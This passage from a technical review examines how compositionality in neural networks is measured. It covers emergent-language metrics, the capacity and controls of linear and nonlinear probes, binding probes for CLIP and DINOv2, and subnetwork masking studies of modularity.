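$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(M;D)-\mathbb{E}[I(M;D)]}{\max(H(M),H(D))-\mathbb{E}[I(M;D)]}.$$

The minimum score is 0 by construction. But a code that gives each description its own arbitrary message gets the maximum of 1, because the formula doesn't depend on the messages' internal structure. This probably explains why two training methods in *CtD* (2026) scored 0.95 and 1.0 on a dataset without compositional structure.

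In *Concept-Best-Matching*, Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) search for the best one-to-one pairing of the networks' individual words with English concepts and count how often it holds. In a game with 50 concepts and one-word messages, one type of channel had a topographic similarity of 0.45 and a matching score of 0.38. The other had a lower topographic similarity (0.07) but a higher matching score (0.73), and its receiver was also more accurate (92% against 86%). Random words would also get a matching score above zero, since the search would still find some best pairing.

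### Regular codes that score like random ones

Korbak and colleagues ran the most systematic calibration. They wrote nine codes for objects with one of 25 colours and one of 25 shapes, and scored the codes with seven metrics. They changed the set of objects where a code required it.

| Code | How an object gets its message |
|---|---|
| Intersective | One letter for the colour, another for the shape |
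| Order-sensitive | The same, but a letter means a colour in first position and a shape in second |
| Negation | A box has its own letter, and a circle is "not box" |
| Context-sensitive | The message names only the properties that the receiver needs |
| Rotated | With colours and shapes numbered, one letter for their difference and one for their sum |
| Entangled | The same, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock |
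| Diagonal | One letter for the sum, one for the place among objects with that sum |
| Holistic | A random message, different for every object |
| Random | Letters drawn independently, so objects may share a message |

The metrics were topographic similarity, positional disentanglement, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, context independence, conflict count (how many times a letter departs from its usual meaning), the accuracy of a newly trained receiver on unseen objects, and tree reconstruction error.

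Nearly all the metrics rated the intersective code high and the random and holistic codes low, as they should. They did worse on the six codes in between, even though a short rule generates every message in each. Topographic similarity, the two disentanglement metrics, context independence and conflict count gave high ratings only to the simplest departures from the intersective code, such as negation and sensitivity to order. Receivers generalized poorly from the negation, context-sensitive, rotated, entangled and diagonal codes. Only TRE rated all six codes high.

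That result depended on the composition function. Korbak and colleagues tried addition, a linear map for each part, and a small neural network with 50 hidden units. The first two gave similar results. The neural network overfitted so badly that even the random and holistic codes had a low error, which is an example of the lookup-table problem. It also failed to capture the structure of the context-sensitive code.

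TRE's success with the entangled code also depends on the number of letters. The published examples have ten letters available for five colours and five shapes. The sums take only nine values, so the clock arithmetic never wraps around and the code is the rotated one with different letters. With only five letters, each letter would occur exactly once with each colour and once with each shape. Knowing only the colour or only the shape would then not help predict the letter, and the best sum of a colour vector and a shape vector would give every letter equal weight.

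Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, use this version with 31 values per property and 31 letters. Excluding self-pairs, its topographic similarity is −0.07. Although that is close to zero, it is about 45 standard deviations below the random average, because the standard deviation for random codes of that size is only 0.0015. The score is this low because objects that share a property never share a letter in the same position, which would almost never happen in a random code. Such a score is strong evidence of structure, but a test that looks only for scores above the random average would miss it.

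Compositionality metrics also miss other kinds of regularity. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* includes an artificial language in which rules change every character twice, somewhat like the vowel in "sing", "sang" and "sung". Almost no metric could distinguish it from a random language, and it was about as hard for new networks to learn. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that languages with high topographic similarity or positional disentanglement are very likely to be compositional, but that these metrics count some kinds of natural variation in how a language expresses meanings as a lack of compositionality.

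A high score is therefore better evidence for compositionality than a low score is against it, provided the language gives different objects different messages.

### Compositionality as compression

The metrics so far reward particular kinds of composition. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, instead ask how much shorter the description of a representation becomes when one is given its symbolic parts. Let $K(Z)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs the representations $Z$. The program has the following form:

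1. It describes each representation by a sentence, a string of symbols from a small vocabulary. Together the sentences are $W$.
2. It defines a function $f$ that turns sentences into vectors.
3. It corrects whatever errors $f$ leaves.

The compositionality of $Z$ is

$$C(Z)=\frac{K(Z)}{K(Z\mid W)}=\frac{K(p_W)+K(W\mid p_W)+K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}{K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)},$$

where $p_W$ is the distribution that the program uses to encode the sentences compactly. The score is high if the representations are varied but a simple $f$ produces them from the sentences. The sentences are not the experimenter's choice, because they belong to the shortest program. In a second version of the definition, for languages, the messages are given and take the place of $W$.

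Specifying 100 objects from a 10×10 grid takes about 100 × 6.6 = 664 bits. A random code needs a separate entry for every message, so $f$ also takes about 664 bits and the score is about 1. For an intersective code, $f$ is a dictionary of 20 letter meanings at 3.3 bits each, or 66 bits, so the score is about 10. The minimum score is 1 for every language, but the maximum depends on the language's size. By the same count, an intersective code for a 25×25 grid scores about 25, which makes it difficult to compare languages of different sizes.

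Elmoznino and colleagues tested the definition on representations they had generated themselves, so they knew the program and could calculate $C$ without estimating it. Both $C$ and topographic similarity were higher when each word had its own vector than when only whole groups of words did. With longer sentences, $C$ rose and topographic similarity fell, while with larger vectors per word, $C$ fell and topographic similarity rose. $C$ also fell as the grammar that built the representations gained more rules. These tests check that the definition fits intuition, but not whether anyone can estimate $C$ for a real network.

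The shortest program cannot be computed in general, so for real languages Elmoznino and colleagues instead train a network to predict objects from messages, adding a few examples at a time, and sum its errors. Languages from ordinary training scored 1, the minimum, which they interpret as an entirely arbitrary mapping. Languages from iterated learning, where new generations of networks learn from the previous generation's messages, scored higher.

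A measured score of 1, the minimum, means that this learner found no usable regularity, but the code may still have one. The entangled code has a very short rule and should score high in theory, but a network that fails to find the rule can't compress the objects. When Kharitonov and Baroni trained recurrent receivers on four fifths of the objects in that code, the receivers recovered only 8% to 10% of the rest.

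In the same study, Elmoznino and colleagues machine-translated English image captions into four languages and compared the sentences with their vectors in a multilingual encoder. Topographic similarity was close to zero for most of the languages and −0.2 for Japanese. Their own measure gave all five languages similar scores, on the assumption that the languages are equally expressive. Edit distance between sentences is a poor guide to meaning, so human languages can score no better than random codes on topographic similarity.

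### Do higher scores predict generalization?

Researchers care about these scores largely because a compositional language should let a receiver understand messages about new combinations. Andreas's 100 pairs of networks gave mixed support for this, since TRE was correlated both with the reward lost on new object pairs (0.50) and with reward itself (0.57). Both correlations remained when Andreas kept only the network pairs that earned more than half of the possible reward on new objects (0.60 and 0.38), so useless languages, such as those with a single constant message, don't fully explain them.

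Chaabouni and colleagues varied the number of properties, values, letters and positions, and tested within each setting whether compositionality correlated with accuracy on new combinations. They found a significant correlation ($p < 0.01$) in only 4 of 141 settings, about as many as chance alone would produce with three metrics per setting. However, they usually trained ten pairs per setting, and with ten points a rank correlation must reach about 0.8 to be significant at this level, so the test could have missed a moderate correlation in every setting.

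Their stronger evidence comes from individual languages. In a game with 10,000 possible objects, languages with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64, so this kind of generalization doesn't require high scores. But even a topographic similarity of 0.11 is far above what random codes score with that many objects, so these languages had some structure.

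Languages with high positional disentanglement usually generalized well. Of those that scored above 0.5, 90% reached an accuracy of over 80% on new combinations, compared with 50% of those that scored above 0.5 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% on topographic similarity. The metrics also barely agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.08 between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement.

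Kharitonov and Baroni wrote the messages themselves instead of training a sender to produce them. Receivers learned from either the intersective code or the entangled one, and had to output either the original two values or their difference and sum.

| Code | Accuracy on new objects, original values | Accuracy on new objects, difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Entangled | 0.08 | 0.97 |

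These figures are for LSTM receivers, a type of recurrent network, and another type gave almost the same figures. On a third task, which mixed the values in a way that matched neither code, both codes failed completely. The receivers generalized when each letter corresponded to one part of the required answer, so compositionality helps if the code's parts are also the parts the task needs. The design makes this result nearly inevitable, but the result does show that no score calculated from the code alone can predict generalization on every task.

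Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept this point but reply that useful parts tend to recur across tasks in the real world. They object mainly to the test, because networks trained with a random tenth of the combinations held out have still seen every value with many partners. They therefore repeated the 10,000-object game with one value that appeared in only three training examples, and tested the networks on its other 196 combinations.

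| Average over 20 runs | Original networks | Networks with modified attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary new combinations | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, combinations with the rare value | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.67 | 0.11 |

No run with low positional disentanglement and low topographic similarity did well on the rare value, and many runs with high scores failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalization, the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues had suggested.

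The harder test is an improvement, because a receiver that has encountered a value only three times must recognize its symbol independently of context. But all the successful runs came from one architecture, which the researchers chose because such networks had done well on similar tests. That architecture could produce both the orderly messages and the generalization without one causing the other. When Auersperger and Pecina trained the original receiver on its own with perfectly regular messages, it averaged only 0.44 on the rare value, against 1.00 for the modified receiver. Much of the difference therefore comes from how well a network can use a compositional language, which no score for the messages measures.

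## When does a probe memorize rather than reveal parts?

The scores so far are based on rebuilding wholes from fitted parts, whereas a probe predicts a part from the whole. Researchers freeze the network, record its vectors and train a classifier to predict one primitive, such as the colour, from each vector. A linear probe gives each possible label $y$ the score $w_y \cdot f(x) + b_y$ and picks the label with the highest score. More flexible probes add one or more hidden layers.

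A probe can predict colours correctly even if colour is not a separate part of the representation. The probe is itself a trained model, and it may have memorized which vectors go with which label.

### How many labelings can a linear probe fit?

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives an exact count. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) and label each one "yes" or "no". Of the $2^N$ possible labelings, a linear probe can fit exactly

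$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

If $N$ is at most $d+1$, this equals $2^N$, so the probe can fit every labeling, however arbitrary.

The proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) adds the points one at a time. If a plane that separates the old points correctly can also pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labeling extends in two ways. If no such plane exists, the labeling extends in only one way. Forcing the plane through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labelings that extend in two ways is the count for the old points in $d-1$ dimensions. Repeating this step gives the sum.

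There are 64 ways to label each of the six coloured shapes yes or no. If the shapes' vectors are in general position, a linear probe can fit 12 of these labelings in one dimension, 32 in two, 52 in three, 62 in four and all 64 in five.

A ViT-L/14 image encoder outputs 768 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any labeling of 769 images, including a random one. With more images, the share of labelings it can fit eventually drops sharply, from over 99.9% for 1,400 images to half for 1,538 and less than one in 20,000 for 1,700. Cover summarizes this as a capacity of two patterns per adjustable weight.

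Hidden layers greatly raise the capacity. *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks* (Kowalczyk, 1993) puts the maximum for networks of simple on-off units at $2n$ patterns per hidden unit, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For a network with 1,024 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the maximum is about two million patterns.

Fitting arbitrary labels doesn't help a probe classify new points. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if planes that fit the training labels can put it on either side. With 768 dimensions and 1,538 randomly labeled training images, a new image is ambiguous with probability 0.96, even when the training labels can be fitted. Testing on new images therefore detects memorization of individual images, but not of words or combinations that also appear in the test set.

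### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure this second kind of memory. They trained probes to tag words with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. In the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so the best possible accuracy is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training set.

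| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the arbitrary one. Shrinking it to ten units barely lowers performance on the real task, so the larger probe had far more capacity than it needed. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't help, and selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

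The difference in accuracy between a real task and its control can also mislead. Hewitt and Liang's second control replaced the grammatical links between words with a fixed rule for each word in the vocabulary, which always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the control. Selectivity was negative mostly because three simple rules are easier to learn than syntax.

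Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a score of 74.48% on random tags for a probe that works by prompting the language model. The paper argues that if only the probe could learn a control task, it should do so from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's own results support this objection. The same type of linear probe scored 65.2% on the control task with ELMo's second layer and 75.7% when the layers above the word vectors were untrained, because word identity was easier to read there.

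These two representations scored almost the same on the real task, at 96.6% and 96.3%, so nearly all of the trained layer's advantage in selectivity (31.4 against 20.6) comes from lower accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang infer that the trained layer's probe relies less on word identity and more on properties that emerged in training. That is plausible, but a layer can also gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognize.

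### Three sets of labels for the coloured shapes

Words are parts of a sentence, so giving them random labels measures how well a probe memorizes parts. A claim about compositionality also needs a measure of how well the probe memorizes wholes. The opening table, which has one number per image, is small enough to work out both. The circles are at 1 (red), 4 (blue) and 7 (green), and the squares are at 3, 6 and 15. Suppose each combination has many images, all close to its number. A linear probe can divide the number line into "yes" and "no" at only one point, while a flexible probe can divide it at as many points as it needs.

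| Labels | Linear probe can fit | Flexible probe can fit | Green square, if held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each combination | 12 of 64 labelings | 64 of 64 | Right half the time |
| Coin toss for each colour | 6 of 8 labelings | 8 of 8 | Right |
| Real colours | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Real shapes | No | Yes | Wrong |

The first row measures how well the probe memorizes whole combinations. The flexible probe perfectly labels new images of the six familiar combinations, even though a coin toss set each combination's label. When the green square is left out of training, the probe can only guess its label, because the other five combinations give no information about it.

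The second row measures memory for parts, which testing on a held-out combination does not reveal. If green means "yes", the probe can learn that from the green circle and then label the green square correctly. If each of the three colours got its own arbitrary label, the control would be the real task with the answers renamed, and selectivity would be close to zero for any representation. Random labels for primitives are therefore informative only when there are so many primitives, as with the words of a language, that storing a label for each one strains the probe's capacity.

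The last two rows use real labels to test whether a probe can still read one part correctly when the other changes. It can for colour, because boundaries at 3.5 and 6.5 separate the colours and the green square, at 15, falls on the green side, even though the additive prediction missed it by 6. Circles and squares alternate along the line, so a flexible shape probe has to switch its answer at 2, 3.5, 5 and 6.5 to fit all five training combinations, and it then misclassifies the green square as a circle.

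With a linear probe, memory for wholes also says something about geometry. If a representation is exactly additive, any linear score $g$ satisfies

$$g(\text{red circle}) + g(\text{blue square}) = g(\text{red square}) + g(\text{blue circle}).$$

No linear probe can then answer "yes" to the first two and "no" to the others. Additive grids are not in general position, so Cover's count overstates how many labelings a linear probe can fit. In an additive representation of the six shapes, it can fit at most 46 of the 64 labelings, whatever the dimension. For an 8×8 grid, it can fit at most about one labeling in 67 million. If the 64 vectors were in general position in 63 dimensions, it could fit every labeling. If a linear probe reads every colour and shape but fails on arbitrary labels for wholes, that is some evidence of additive structure.

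Uselis and colleagues warn about high-capacity readouts. Their basic definition requires only that some readout correctly identify every part of every combination, which a lookup table can do. They therefore also require transferability, meaning that a readout trained on a permitted subset of the combinations must be correct on all of them.

When the test set contains only new wholes, subtracting the score of a control for wholes can inflate selectivity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked probes through the training of two Pythia language models. Some of the probes predicted properties of word sequences, such as how strongly two words attract each other. The control assigned an arbitrary label to each sequence, and no test sequence had occurred in training. The control R² was negative throughout, so subtracting it made selectivity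 higher than the real probe's own score. The split had already ruled out memorization of whole sequences, so the held-out score alone would have been a better measure.

Different shortcuts require different control labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position. One control gave each position an arbitrary label. A stricter one shuffled the real labels within each position, and all 50 probes at the layers of interest still beat it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.28 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

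### Is the information already in the input?

Held-out combinations catch memorization, but a powerful probe may do something else: work out the colour for itself. Given enough images, a large network can learn to recognize green squares from raw pixels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the answer. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$:

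$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H_q$ is the average number of bits by which the probe $q$ misses the right answer. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

If a network gives every sentence a different representation, one could in principle recover the sentence from its representation, which therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. By the same argument, any encoder that keeps three equally common colours apart has $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of information about colour, whether its vectors are additive, random or just a copy of the pixels, so measuring mutual information can't distinguish these cases.

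Pimentel and colleagues also dispute penalizing memorization. They point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, and that learning words is largely memorization too. This objection is fair for parts of speech but weaker for compositionality, because memorizing a separate entry for every whole is the rival hypothesis.

Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing control tasks with control functions, which remove something from the representation itself. One control function replaces BERT's context-dependent vectors with a fixed vector for each word, so the difference in information is what context adds. In English, the remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 0.39 bits with fixed vectors to 0.23 with BERT. But BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and for Turkish it was 0.13 bits worse. Context can't actually add negative information here,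 and Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too little data to find everything the vectors contained. They conclude that future work should instead study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do offer one. Imagine a sender who knows all the labels and a receiver who has only the representations. The question is how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. In what they call the online code, the procedure is as follows:

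1. Send the labels of the first 0.1% of the data without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
2. Let both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the data run out.

The total is low if the probe learns the rule from a few examples. Arbitrary labels are expensive even if the probe eventually gets them all right, because each has to be paid for before it can be learned. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers:

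| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Code length, real (kilobits) | Code length, control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, probe accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Across ten probe settings, accuracy wrongly ranked the random tags above the real ones eight times, while code length never did.

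A second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes hidden units that add more bits than they save. It left 33 to 75 units per hidden layer for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones. The two codes usually agree, but they differed in a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing. ELMo's second layer needed fewer bits than a randomized version under the online code (55 kilobits against 65) and slightly more under the variational code (56.8 against 54.3).

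Description length addresses Pimentel and colleagues' objection because it measures how hard information is to extract as well as whether it is there, but it doesn't replace testing on held-out combinations. With the six coloured shapes, the first block of data would probably contain every combination, and memorizing six wholes takes a description hardly longer than learning three colours does. The difference in length is large only on large grids, such as the 10×10×10 one, with 1,000 wholes and 30 primitives. For small grids, one could send the data one combination at a time, so that each new combination tests what the probe learned from the earlier ones.

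### Which colour belongs to which object?

Recent studies of composed concepts are mostly about binding, or which properties belong to which object. An image of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue cube and a red sphere, so a list of parts can't distinguish them. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained a linear probe for each kind of object to predict its colour in two-object scenes. On scenes of simple rendered shapes, the probes scored 0.96 with CLIP's image vectors and 1.00 with its text vectors, compared with 0.12 for guessing among the eight possible colours.

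The paper keeps each binding pair in a single part of the data to prevent memorization. However, each held-out item must be larger than a single coloured object, because a probe for cubes can't learn the answer "blue" without seeing a blue cube. The scores therefore show that the probe can still read one object's colour when the other object changes, but not that it can read the colour in a new combination of colour and shape.

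The more informative control is a pair of encoders trained from scratch to recognize all the attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. If the encoders had stored only a list of parts, the probe would have had to guess between two colours and would have scored about 0.5, so they must have kept some binding that their training never rewarded. CLIP still has an advantage, but it is much smaller than the comparison with 0.12 suggests, especially for text.

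In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used images that each contained 18 of the 64 possible objects made from eight colours and eight shapes. They probed the summary vector of the vision model DINOv2 and estimated how many bits it contains about which objects are present. Then they subtracted the bits about which colours and shapes are present, which left the bits about binding, meaning which colour goes with which shape.

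| Probe | Information about objects (of 39.9 bits) | Beyond colours and shapes (of 32.9 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Quadratic | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Deep network | 19.4 | 13.9 |

Linear probes find practically no binding in the vector, but the quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates, finds more than a third of it. The extra capacity doesn't seem to have gone into memorizing images, because the test images used selections of colours and shapes that never occurred in training, and the deep probe's loss was nearly the same on both sets (20.6 bits against 19.9).

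All 64 objects occurred in training, so the split does not rule out that the probe memorized individual objects. Another of their probes has less capacity to do so because it uses one set of weights for "red" in every red object and one for "square" in every square, with only a constant specific to each combination. It has a sixth of the quadratic probe's parameters, and its loss is only 2.4 bits higher. Most of what the quadratic probe decodes can therefore be decoded through reusable parts.

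Probes that identify whole objects are weaker evidence about parts. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) rebuilt CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes as sums of one vector per object and trained probes to identify the objects. Guessing among 400 objects would score 0.0025, but a baseline labelled "Random" scored 0.82 for text and 0.90 for images, close to CLIP's 0.99 and 0.98. An object probe can also succeed when every combination has its own unrelated vector, and something like this seems to happen in CLIP. No simple network could predict CLIP's object vectors from colour and shape, so the encoder may be memorizing combinations, rather than the probe. In small transformers they trained from scratch on enough combinations, a simple rule did predict the object vectors, by multiplying the contributions of colour and shape instead of adding them.

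## Does a separate subnetwork for each subtask show that a network is built from parts?

Researchers use probes to look for parts in a network's vectors, but they can also look in its weights. In the founding study of structural compositionality, Lepori and colleagues removed the weights for one subtask and tested the network on the other. They found the relevant weights by training, so their method, like a probe, may create the structure it is meant to detect.

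### A rule with two conditions

In each example, the network has to pick the odd one out of four images, three of which follow a rule. Under the Inside-Contact rule, one shape must be inside another and also touch it. The network turns each image into a vector, compares all pairs by their dot products and picks the image least similar to the rest. Random guessing is right 25% of the time.

A network could learn one detector for "inside" and another for "contact", or it could learn a single template of a correct image. Either would solve the task, so Lepori and colleagues built two test sets in which the odd image fails only one of the two conditions. In the inside test, the shapes in the odd image touch, but neither is inside the other. In the contact test, one shape is inside the other without touching it. The other three images always satisfy both conditions.

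Two more image rules combine these conditions with the number of shapes. The language rules concern grammatical number. One requires the subject and the verb to both be singular (or, in a second version, both plural). The other requires the same of a pronoun such as "himself" and the noun it refers to.

### Learning a mask over frozen weights

After training a network on the full rule, Lepori and colleagues froze its weights $w$ and searched for a mask $m$, which has a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to set to zero. They trained the mask on a task with only one condition. For "inside", every image with one shape inside the other followed the rule, whether or not the shapes touched. The mask should minimize

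$$L_{\text{inside}}\big(f(\cdot\,; w \odot m)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

$L_{\text{inside}}$ is the loss on the one-condition task, $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry, and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ counts the weights kept. With $\lambda = 10^{-8}$, keeping all 27.9 million maskable weights of a ResNet50, a standard image network, adds 0.28 to the loss. Guessing among four images gives a loss of 1.39, so the penalty favours small masks only weakly.

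Nobody can try every mask, and gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly. The method, called continuous sparsification, therefore gives each weight an adjustable number $s$ and replaces the mask entry by

$$\sigma(\beta s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}.$$

During training, $\beta$ rises to 200 while the original weights stay fixed. An $s$ of 0.05 gives a mask entry of 0.51 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.99995 when $\beta$ is 200, while an $s$ of −0.05 gives 0.49 and 0.00005. At the end, each mask entry becomes 1 if its $s$ is positive and 0 if its $s$ is negative.

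The mask for "inside" selects a subnetwork, and inverting the mask leaves the rest of the network. If the network has separate parts, the subnetwork should do better on the inside test than on the contact test, and the rest of the network should do the reverse. If the network has only a template, neither should do better on one test than the other. Lepori and colleagues raise any accuracy below 25% to 25%, then report differences in accuracy between the tests.

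### Selective subnetworks, and less selective damage

They trained three networks per rule for each of three architectures: ResNet50, the larger Wide ResNet50 and BERT-Small, a four-layer language model. They then trained three masks for each network in each condition. They left out a fourth architecture, the Vision Transformer, because it never got above 86% accuracy on any rule. Nearly all the other networks exceeded 99%, but one ResNet50 reached only 75.9% on Inside-Contact.

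Pooling the singular and plural versions gives 16 combinations of architecture, rule and condition. The subnetworks were significantly selective in all 16, but removing them had a significantly selective effect in only eight: three of six for ResNet50, two of six for Wide ResNet50 and three of four for BERT-Small. Starting BERT-Small from pretrained weights made the effects of removal more consistent, but pretraining had no clear benefit for ResNet50.

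Lepori and colleagues conclude that many networks implement subtasks in modular subnetworks, though most do not separate them perfectly. Their significance tests deserve some caution because each image result comes from only three networks. The tests rightly group results by network, but standard errors calculated from so few groups are often far too small. This probably explains why one effect is 72 times its standard error.

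The removal results are also stronger evidence when they come in pairs. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses neuroscience's standard of double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first function and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. A single selective injury may only mean that the impaired function is more fragile. In Lepori and colleagues' networks, ResNet50 on Inside-Number and BERT-Small on pronouns show significant effects for both conditions. On Number-Contact, both image architectures show a significant effect only for contact.

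### Subnetworks in random weights

A mask can produce abilities that the network never had. Lepori and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Ramanujan and colleagues found subnetworks that perform well inside networks with random weights.

A mask determines which weights are added up, though it can't change them. If 20 parallel connections with random strengths carry the same signal, they have $2^{20}$, or about a million, subsets. For any moderate target strength, the total of some subset will usually be close. A mask over BERT-Small has 12.8 million entries and is trained on 9,500 examples in the agreement tasks, so it has ample capacity to learn something itself.

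Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on randomly initialized ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks. The masks again produced subnetworks that did better on the condition the masks were trained for. In ResNet50, none of the six differences in selectivity between trained and random networks was significant at the 5% level. In BERT-Small, three of the four differences were significant, but the signs of the published coefficients suggest that the random networks had the more selective subnetworks. A selective subnetwork by itself is therefore no evidence that the trained network has separate parts.

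The evidence has to come from removing the subnetworks. The table gives the test statistics for the resulting accuracy differences, compared first with zero and then with the random networks. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

| Network and rule | Subnetwork removed | Compared with zero | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Inside-Contact | Inside | 1.42 | 2.44 |
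| ResNet50, Inside-Contact | Contact | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| ResNet50, Inside-Number | Inside | 29.20 | 29.20 |
| ResNet50, Inside-Number | Number | 21.73 | 48.95 |
| ResNet50, Number-Contact | Contact | 40.26 | 57.47 |
| ResNet50, Number-Contact | Number | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| BERT-Small, agreement | Subject | 14.72 | 19.17 |
| BERT-Small, agreement | Verb | 1.70 | 70.08 |
| BERT-Small, pronouns | Pronoun | 5.60 | 122.64 |
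| BERT-Small, pronouns | Noun it refers to | 17.83 | 17.87 |

Three results do not differ significantly from those of random networks. Two are the two conditions of Inside-Contact, the study's introductory example, and the third is number in Number-Contact. All three had also failed the comparison with zero.

That agreement is expected because the random ResNet50s were at chance on both tests after removal, which made the difference between the tests about zero. The control adds very little here, since comparing a trained ResNet50's difference with a random one's is almost the same as comparing it with zero. For "inside" in Inside-Number, the statistic is identical.

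In BERT-Small, removing the subnetwork from a random network often had the opposite of the predicted effect, leaving accuracy high on the condition the mask had been trained for and low on the other. Lepori and colleagues call this surprising, but a simple linear example could explain it. Suppose four connections carry the signal for the subject's number, with strengths 3, 2, −3 and −2. They cancel, so the whole network doesn't respond to the subject's number. A mask that keeps the 3 and the 2 gives a response of 5, and the discarded connections give −5. The odd-one-out task depends on how different the vectors are, not on the direction of the difference, so the kept and discarded connections can each solve it.

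In a trained network that already uses the signal, the connections don't cancel, and a mask that captures the whole response leaves little of it in the remaining connections. Removal can therefore distinguish a signal that the network uses from one that the mask created. But the reversal in random networks also makes it easier for trained networks to differ from the control. Removing the verb subnetwork had no significant selective effect in the trained networks, and the comparison with random networks is significant only because the random networks changed in the opposite direction.

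Lepori and colleagues report this control only for ResNet50 and BERT-Small trained from scratch. If each image rule had three random networks to match the three trained ones, there would be only 20 ways to assign the labels "trained" and "random", so an exact permutation test couldn't give a p-value below 0.05.

### Settings chosen for the trained networks

Lepori and colleagues also tuned the mask settings only on the trained networks, then used the chosen settings for the random ones. For every trained network and condition, they tried 24 combinations: two learning rates, four starting values for $s$ and three choices of which layers to mask. They kept the combinations that gave a subnetwork with at least 90% accuracy on its own task, then picked the one with the most selective removal effect, which is the same quantity that the study reports as its result.

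If the 24 scores were independent noise, the best would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. The actual bias from picking the best is smaller, because the settings are related and the reported results come from three new masks and separate test images, not the validation images used in the search. Luck in a single run therefore doesn't carry over to the reported results, though a stable quirk of the chosen setting does.

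Suppose a network has no separate detectors, but removing a few late weights happens to hurt "inside" more than "contact", while removing many weights throughout the network does the opposite. The search would choose the first setting for the inside mask and the second for the contact mask, and the result would look like a double dissociation.

Some of the chosen masks do differ this much. In one ResNet50 trained on Number-Contact, the contact masks keep about 42% of the weights from the fourth stage onward, while the number masks keep 1% to 2% of the weights in the whole network. The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from one of the ResNet50s trained on Inside-Number, whose masks cover the same layers and keep similar shares of the weights (about 27% for "inside" and 15% for "number").

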